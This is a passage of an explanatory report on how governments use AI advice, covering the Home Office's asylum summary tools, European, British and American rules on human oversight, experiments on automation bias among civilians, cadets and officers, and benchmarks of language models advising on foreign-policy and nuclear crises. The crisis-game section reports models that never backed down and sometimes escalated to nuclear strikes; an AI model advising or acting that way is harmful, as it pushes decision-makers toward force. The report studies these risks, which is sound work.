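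The government did not change its position on informing applicants. Norris confirmed that claimants receive no details of the process or the tools, and that AI had not changed this. Asked whether the department had used the government's AI Playbook, he replied that it followed all government guidance but that the pilots predated the Playbook. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) treats this as confirmation that the department did not follow the Playbook's principles, which goes further than what he said. But the paper is right that the Playbook came out in February 2025, before either tool reached all caseworkers, so the timing of the pilots does not explain what happened afterwards.

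In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* used ministers' letters and freedom of information replies to describe the tools in daily use. Of the 203 summaries that specialists had sampled between April and July, 22 per cent failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage failed again, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. It is unclear what counted as a failure, so these figures do not prove that the tool performed worse than in the pilot, where the figure was 9 per cent.

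The size of the sample is more worrying, because it covered only about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases. If each case had one summary and the pilot's error rate still held, some 6,300 faulty summaries would have reached caseworkers in four months, with no specialist removing them first. The main protection would then be caseworkers reading the transcripts. In April Norris told parliament that testing of the search tool was continuing, but in August another minister confirmed that it had stopped.

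EIN also reports the campaigners' calculation that monthly decisions fell by about 42 per cent from the same period of 2025, while the time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. Many other things affect an asylum system, so these figures are weak evidence about the tools, though they do show that saving minutes on each case did not visibly speed up the whole system. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the government's borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but has not confirmed that any will cover the tools.

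### The European rules

In the European Union, a tool like the Home Office's might fall under the AI Act of 2024. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

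This is close to effective control, but the list omits time. A competent official with full power to override may still have only four minutes per file. Some decision support is also exempt. A system on the high-risk list does not count as high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. The maker of an interview summariser would have an incentive to call it preparatory. Given what the Home Office pilot showed about missing facts, a regulator should be slow to agree.

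The original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as asylum until December 2027 at the latest, so when Article 14 binds an asylum authority depends on that amendment.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a company. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a foreign ministry is not exempt simply because it is a foreign ministry. If it used one chatbot both to sort visa applications and to assess threats, it could not claim the exemption, because the chatbot would not be used exclusively for national security.

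Europe's older data protection law may cover more decision support than its drafters expected. It restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself such a decision when the bank receiving it drew strongly on it, even with a human at the end of the process. The ruling concerned loans, and the data protection law does not apply to national security, but the same reasoning would raise legal doubts about an immigration office whose staff nearly always followed a score.

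The Council of Europe, a separate body of 46 states, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It calls for effective safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. The official commentary, which the barristers quote, recommends that people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee any system that "substantially informs or takes decisions" with such effects. "Substantially informs" would include many summaries and assessments. But the convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Britain has signed the convention but has not written it into domestic law.

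### Britain and the United States

Britain has no general AI statute. The government's AI Playbook of February 2025 contains ten principles for public bodies, and the fourth calls for meaningful human control at the right stage. The barristers read this as ruling out rubber-stamping. They doubt that a court would enforce the Playbook as a whole directly, though judges could use it when deciding what was reasonable or fair. A ministry therefore needs no exemption to depart from it. British data protection law, as amended in 2025, does have legal force, and treats a decision about a person as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". A caseworker easily provides such involvement by reading the file.

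The main text for American civilian agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights, safety or similar interests. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, trained operators, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

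The words "principal basis" leave a gap where ministries use AI most. An agency could say that a summary of embassy cables was not the principal basis for a decision, because an official used it to write a paper and someone else decided. The memorandum also excludes national security systems. In American law, these include systems for intelligence work, military command, and handling information classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy. The memorandum covers the State Department's unclassified chatbot but would not cover a classified version doing the same work.

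In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a separate framework for national security systems. It prohibited agencies from removing human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and from letting AI make the final determination of a person's immigration status. Agencies also could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The last rule was unusual among rules on AI because it covered the decision support that ministers receive. The framework was presidential policy with no statute behind it, so a president can replace it without asking Congress. In January 2025 the Trump administration ordered a review of the AI policies it had inherited.

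### What the presidents agreed

Governments have made political promises to each other, which no court can enforce. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according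 to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the promise of 2024, but it rests on his word, and "involved" is a weak term that would include an officer who presses a button on a machine's advice. The Chinese phrase is stronger but so general that it is hard to imagine what would breach it. Neither version specifies which humans, at what stage, or how one country would know that the other had kept its promise.

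### The decisions left over

| Instrument | Human involvement it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), Articles 14 and 26 | For listed high-risk uses, competent people who can understand, disregard, reverse and stop the system | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes; some preparatory tools; uses not on the list |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Effective safeguards, with human oversight recommended where AI substantially informs decisions on human rights | National defence; a state may also leave out activities that protect its national security |
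| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Oversight by trained people where AI is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | National security systems; uses with a written waiver |
| US national security framework (2024) | Human involvement in nuclear decisions; no final immigration rulings by AI; warnings on reports based solely on AI | Civilian systems; a president can replace it |
| UK AI Playbook (2025) | Meaningful human control at the right stage | Needs no exemption, because it is guidance |
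| US and Chinese statements (November 2026) | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's spoken account | Everything else; no published joint text |

The national security exemptions explain only part of the gap in the rules. If the ministry in the police-training case were in the EU and used an ordinary chatbot on unclassified reports, Article 2(3) would probably not exempt it. Article 14's human oversight requirements still would not apply, because decisions on foreign aid are not on the high-risk list. The lists focus on government actions towards identifiable people, such as refusing a visa or scoring a suspect, while foreign policy mostly consists of dealings between governments.

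No binding AI-specific rule therefore requires human control when a British or EU foreign minister uses AI advice to recognise a government, expel an ambassador, settle a negotiating position or choose a sanctions policy. The same is true of most intelligence assessments and of advice to a cabinet on whether to use force. In the United States, the 2024 framework covered some classified work of this kind, but only while a president kept it in force.

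The older law governs these decisions. Where a statute confers the power, as with export licences, an authorised person has to exercise it with an open mind, and a court may ask what that person knew. British and American judges usually decline to review decisions made under powers that come from the constitution or the Crown, such as recognising a foreign government. A minister who adopted a model's recommendation on such a matter without reading the file might break no rule that a court would enforce, though Parliament could demand an explanation if it found out.

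## Do officials still judge for themselves once an AI has advised them?

When no court will ask whether a foreign minister read the file, much depends on how people respond to a machine's answer. They can trust it too much or too little, and both errors have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automatic tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that established practice had leaned towards the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer.

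The Patriot accidents are examples of automation bias, and the Vincennes incident is one of algorithm aversion. Automation bias can also be a failure to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a minister never asks which police unit beat the detainees because the summary did not name one.

### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds, in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds for each picture.

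In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a teammate's recommendation, and could then keep or switch their answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI by combining familiarity (having heard or read about it), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (such as programming). The estimated chance that someone switched after AI advice rose and then fell as these scores increased.

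| AI background | Switched at lowest score | Switched at peak | Switched at highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher trust in AI among people who know a little about it to overconfidence. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails. If they are right, a ministry that gives its staff a one-hour introduction to AI could make them more trusting without making them more careful.

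The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It counts every switch, including switches to the right answer, so the peak shows where people relied on AI most, which may not be where they relied on it wrongly. The upper end is also based on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Participants got an average of 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with about 50 per cent from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. It seems sensible that those who failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

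### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516), and the civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These figures understate the risk because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

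They also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is open to doubt because the analysis may include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper describes only rounds in which the AI contradicted it. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets would have had about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. The analysis contains almost as many, 516. If some of these are rounds in which the AI confirmed a right answer, some of the apparent rejections came from people who had nothing to change. This problem doesn't affect the finding about wrong advice, because nobody can switch to a wrong answer they have already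 given.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The researchers reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since then. This reply is hard to reconcile with their own theory that familiarity with AI changes how much people rely on it.

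In the statistical model that compared how the groups handled wrong advice, neither a person's AI background nor their practice score predicted mistakes, but being at West Point predicted fewer of them. The cadets' advantage could have come from military discipline, motivation or attention as easily as from lessons about AI, which complicates the case for AI training.

### From the aircraft to the submission

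Horowitz and Kahn defended using ordinary adults as participants partly by arguing that fairly junior military staff, not people in the White House, identify aircraft. For the same reason, it is risky to apply the results to a minister.

A participant could see the right answer to an easy picture by looking harder, but a minister cannot check a two-page submission that way because the cables behind it are somewhere else. She also has to weigh legal advice, allies and her own government's aims, and for many of her decisions no one can say afterwards which answer was correct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that both time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance. She usually has days instead of seconds, which might reduce that risk, but her work is far more complex than the aircraft task. The experiment therefore cannot show whether she would rely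 on AI more or less than a cadet.

Another difference is that every participant in these experiments committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and people tend to stick with what they have already said. In a ministry, the AI summary or draft often comes first, and the official forms a view while reading it. The low rates of automation bias in the experiments may therefore be partly due to this initial commitment, a safeguard that most offices lack.

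The AI in the aircraft task was also designed to be wrong about half the time. A ministry would not keep using a tool that inaccurate for long. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might be less alert to those that remained.

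Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people notice what an AI has left out, because participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. This is probably the most important gap for a ministry that uses AI mainly to summarise.

### Officers and the decision to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real work by using a replica of a military AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially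 if the strike could cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky fairly complains that legal scholars often assume, without evidence, that people will defer to machines. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that it compares AI with human advisers, so an officer who approved strikes too readily whoever advised him would show no automation bias on this measure.

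A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants had been more careful because researchers were watching, and pointed to reports that Israeli operators had approved suggestions from Lavender, a real targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, much of the human judgement happened before any operator saw a name. Ministries make a similar choice when someone decides what an AI summary should treat as important.

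People may also ignore AI altogether. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, and their findings suggest that people do not always consider an AI tool's data. An official who behaved like this would keep her independence, but a note in the file that she had "consulted" the AI would be misleading.

The participants in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) are the closest to senior officials in any of these experiments. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the United States draws its generals and admirals. Most were aged between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the army had adopted a new AI technology, and rated how much they trusted the technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features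 of these descriptions, including the technology's accuracy, how much control people kept, who regulated it and how many civilians died.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

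Officers can easily say this in a survey, but Lushenko did not test whether they would reject a bad recommendation. He concedes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The scenarios also described technology used on the battlefield, though his subject is advice to leaders. He argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one setting to the other, but an officer who objects to a machine firing by itself might readily accept a machine's summary of the enemy's intentions.

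### Green's case against relying on human checks

The officers in Lushenko's study trusted AI more when people kept some control over it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such reassurance can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they relied on human oversight in three ways. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, others let officials depart from the machine's advice, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement.

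Green first objects that people cannot do the job these policies give them. An agency can escape a ban on fully automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from the advice of tools that estimate a defendant's risk, but they did so to detain people when the tool recommended release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

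Green also thinks that the usual components of meaningful oversight do not solve the problem. He cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Even people who do not simply follow an algorithm's advice give more weight to the factors it emphasises. In simulated court decisions, seeing a risk score led participants to give risk more weight relative to other factors.

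Green's second objection is that if the checking does not work, a rule requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use. The rule also moves the blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the junior official who was supposed to catch its mistakes. He says that when policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

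This is a serious problem for any ministry that answers questions about AI by saying that a human takes the final decision. But Green's evidence comes largely from courts, police forces and welfare offices, where a tool predicts something about a person and researchers can compare the prediction with what happened. He judges oversight by whether it improves outcomes. A foreign minister's decision also expresses what the government wants, and she is entitled to reject a recommendation based on different priorities, even if its facts are correct. Green's argument therefore applies fully to the facts in her submission, but much less to her choice of policy.

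There is also evidence that people can catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined an American child welfare agency whose staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. Green himself acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They may have succeeded because they knew things about the families besides the score. A minister who sees only an AI digest has no comparable information to check it against.

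Green would let governments keep using algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would have to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and then win approval after public review. Public review is difficult for secret systems, but a ministry could adopt the rest of the proposal now. It would stop counting "an official will check this" as a safeguard until it had evidence that officials who did this work caught errors.

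### Training, test records and first judgements

The cadet study and the research that Green cites appear to disagree about training because they concern different things. An instruction to verify a system's output asks people to be careful, whereas West Point students spend years learning to make decisions with serious consequences, and they practised the aircraft task with feedback before taking any advice on it. A ministry would probably gain more by letting officials compare AI summaries with the original cables and see what they had missed than by reminding them that AI makes mistakes. No experiment described here has tested this on diplomats.

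The findings on explanations conflict more sharply. The Israeli researchers found that explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, while Green reports that they can make people trust bad advice. Both can be true, because making people more willing to accept a recommendation helps only when the recommendation is good. The gap in approvals between AI and human advice does not show how often participants decided correctly. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get people to verify an output independently. For a summary, this means linking each claim to the cable or page it came from, which the Home Office's asylum summaries did not do in the pilot. A model-generated explanation of why the claim is true would be a poor substitute for that link.

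Telling people how well a tool has performed can affect how they respond to its advice. In the cadet study, participants switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had a good testing record and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, and they hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. The civilians in the comparison group barely reacted to the testing record. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, which it would be in an office where the label was accurate. But in the experiment, advisers with either label were equally likely to be wrong. Cadets who believed the label were trusting a description, as a minister might trust a supplier's brochure. An error rate is useful if someone measured it on the same sort of work, and a rate for summarising news articles is a poor guide to how well a tool will summarise encrypted cables.

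Some direct evidence supports asking people to think before they see an AI's advice. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on "cognitive forcing functions", small obstacles that make a person stop and reason. One version made participants decide for themselves before the AI's recommendation appeared, and another made them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. Officials would probably dislike them too, and if a ministry required such a step for every routine letter, people would soon type anything to get past it. It makes more sense to reserve the step for submissions where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

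A desk officer could write two lines on what she would recommend and why before she opens an AI draft. This protects her judgement only if she formed it from material that the AI had not selected.

Being answerable to other people may also help officials judge for themselves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and suggests that this matters for prominent decision-makers such as judges. Ministers are at least as prominent. But fear of blame for overruling a machine that was right can make them more likely to defer to it.

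### Advice that suits the policy

People can accept some AI advice and reject the rest without judging any of it well. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence. In their experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, but with both, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

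Selective adherence did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. They ran this test shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence is not inevitable, though it may take a painful event to make officials watch for it.

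In politics, the temptation probably comes from policy preferences more often than from stereotypes. Suppose the minister in the police-training case wants to keep the programme because the partner country helps with counter-terrorism. He accepts an AI assessment that officers from the programme probably took no part in the beatings, but he would have asked for a second opinion on an assessment that they probably did. Each response is defensible by itself, but over a year of such decisions his staff would correct the errors that hurt his policy and leave the ones that helped it. His record would still include a fair number of overrides, which could be mistaken for evidence of independent judgment.

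Ministers treated human advisers this way long before AI, and none of the experiments described here tested ministers choosing between policies. Some evidence hints that what people want affects what they approve. A reader of *Black Box Warfare* commented on Schneier's post that participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. According to Green, when American judges departed from the algorithm, they mostly did so in favour of detention.

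A chatbot makes it easier for an official to keep asking until the advice suits the minister, and makes this harder to notice. The official can rephrase a question several times and put only the last version in the file. An analyst asked the same question four times would probably complain, or at least mention it to a colleague.

Before he sees the assessment, the minister would do better to write down which facts would change his mind than to write down his view. Recording his view would not solve this problem, and could make it worse by committing him to the policy he already prefers. A minister who has written that he would suspend the funding if officers from the programme took part will find it harder to decide afterwards that the evidence of their involvement needs another month of study.

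## How reliable is AI advice on crises, foreign policy and law?

The less reliable AI advice is, the more problems an official has to catch. The advice is inaccurate if it gets the facts or the law wrong. It is unstable if the answer changes when someone rephrases the question, repeats it or asks it from another account. It leans if, over many cases, it favours one kind of policy, such as force over negotiation.

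In the police-training case, a summary is inaccurate if it leaves out the police unit's name. A recommendation is unstable if it changes from "suspend" to "continue" because the desk officer worded her request differently. A model is biased toward suspension if it recommends it in nearly every such case, whatever the evidence. A stable model can still be wrong every time, so an official who asks twice and gets the same answer has learned little about whether it is true.

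Accuracy is the hardest of these to measure, because most foreign policy questions have no known correct answer to check against. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) gives several reasons: governments hide what they want, nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy, and officials pursue security, trade and their own political survival at the same time. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and identified 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy. That count would not include any tests that ministries run in secret.

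### Which way the advice leans

The best-known test of AI leanings is the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. It consists of 400 invented situations with two or three options each, divided equally among escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers replaced the placeholders "Actor A" and "Actor B" with real countries and collected 66,473 observations.

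*Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covers eight models from 2024, so its results are now historical. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other two models were the larger Llama and Mixtral. When the only choice was whether to use force, Claude recommended force about 17 per cent of the time and the smaller Llama about 45 per cent.

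CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* found that every model was more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising Russia or China. The models also strongly preferred cooperation, above all when advising the United States and Britain. CSIS attributes these patterns to the training data. That explanation is plausible, but testing the models' answers cannot confirm it.

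A model's leaning does a different kind of damage from a random mistake because it pushes every submission in the same direction. If a ministry had replaced that Claude model with that Llama model, it would have received about 28 more recommendations to use force in every hundred such crises, even though no minister had chosen a tougher policy. The State Department has already changed the model behind StateChat once.

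In August 2026 several of the same researchers published a test of eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, which the researchers wrote. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons stayed below 2 per cent for every model.

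Several of the old patterns do not appear in these results. The United States, which the older models had nudged towards escalation, now had the lowest average rate of nuclear recommendations, at 10 per cent. North Korea had the highest, at 31 per cent, and the ranking did not divide Western states from the rest. The 2024 Gemini was among the more escalatory models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58 per cent), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent). The preference for cooperation did not extend to arms control, where GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. DeepSeek was still among the more forceful models and Claude among the more cautious.

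The two tests used different scenarios and options, so it is unclear how much of this change comes from the models. Even so, a ministry would be unwise to assume that a leaning measured in 2024, or on another subject, applies to the system it uses now. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* repeats the claim, from CSIS's work on older models, that AI is "hawkish to a fault", but the 2026 results don't support such a broad claim.

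Jensen and colleagues also do not call every difference between countries a bias. Pakistan's doctrine threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a good adviser to Pakistan might mention nuclear threats more often than an adviser to India. The researchers collected no answers from human experts, so it is unclear whether diplomats would have leaned less.

### Simulated crises

Multiple-choice questions leave out how the other side would reply. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The software occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate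 an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about the accident.

In 329 turns, no model gave way or withdrew. Under pressure, models at most reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and a few games reached strategic nuclear attack.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline and a third of them when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A ministry that tests a model in exercises without time pressure may therefore learn little about the advice it would get in an urgent crisis.

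The numbers are small, though. Claude's record against GPT-5.2 went from 3–0 to 0–3, but that is only six games in all. Every game also produced a winner, so the design may have left little room for a settlement both sides could accept. The models were playing leaders, whereas a ministry would ask for advice that a person could refuse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes the press coverage of Payne's study to a long tradition of films linking AI with nuclear weapons, which may well explain the headlines but not why no model backed down.

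Payne's games had no human players for comparison. He cites an earlier experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Researchers should repeat that comparison with current models, because a ministry needs to know whether a model is more aggressive than its own staff.

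### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues asked every model each question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers the same | Mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
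| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the options each time, but the order had only a small effect on crisis answers. A ministry that chose a less random setting would get the same answer more often, but this would hide the model's uncertainty without improving the answer.

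A model that gives inconsistent answers can also appear to favour one option. DeepSeek was among the models that recommended nuclear options most often, but 78 per cent of its nuclear recommendations were on questions for which it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run. An official who asked only once would see a firm recommendation and not know that the next run might contradict it.

Wording had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. Officials write sentences like these in real submissions, often because they are true, and few would think of them as part of the question.

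### President Lee asks Gemini

A public example of unstable AI advice came from South Korea in October 2026. On 2 October the country replaced its prosecution service with two agencies, the Public Prosecution Office and the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of both to attend cabinet meetings. Earlier governments had kept such officials away because their agencies might have to investigate the president or his ministers. No prosecutor general had attended in 25 years, according to *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (Phoenix News (凤凰网), 2026), which relays a report from the newspaper Chosun Ilbo.

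The head of the investigation agency attended on 20 October, and the opposition protested. The next day Lee published a post headed "I asked Gemini", with an answer from Google's chatbot. *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026) reports that the post called the demand to exclude the two heads "a sophistry" that denied the president's authority. It cited the constitution and the Government Organization Act, under which the president directs and supervises the heads of all central administrative agencies.

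Lee's opponents then asked Gemini themselves, and *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) collected their results. Kim Jae-won of the main opposition party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and received the answer that it could create that perception. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that he had received an answer calling regular attendance inappropriate. The party's leader asked about Lee's criminal trials, which have been on hold since Lee took office, and reported the reply "Of course they should resume". Another politician suggested replacing the president with Gemini.

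Chosun Ilbo also asked Gemini whether the arrangement was right, and Gemini answered that such officials were not, in principle, among those who attend. The HuffPost Korea reporter Kim Dae-cheol (2026) ran the most useful test, reported in *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박*. He asked how to view the officials' attendance in the light of the constitution and the Act, and got arguments for and against. When he restarted the program and asked exactly the same question, the answer was firmly against attendance.

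On 22 October Lee's office replied that he had checked facts about the law. "He was not asking AI about how to govern," said Sung Ki-hong, his public relations secretary. Sung also pointed out that Lee had made the same argument in cabinet on 13 October (Park Ji-won, 2026, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*).

Some of these answers conflict less than the politicians claimed. The law may allow an official to attend a meeting even if excluding him would be wiser, and Lee's office was right that anyone can look up the Act's provisions. But the answer he published went well beyond legal fact by describing his critics' argument as sophistry.

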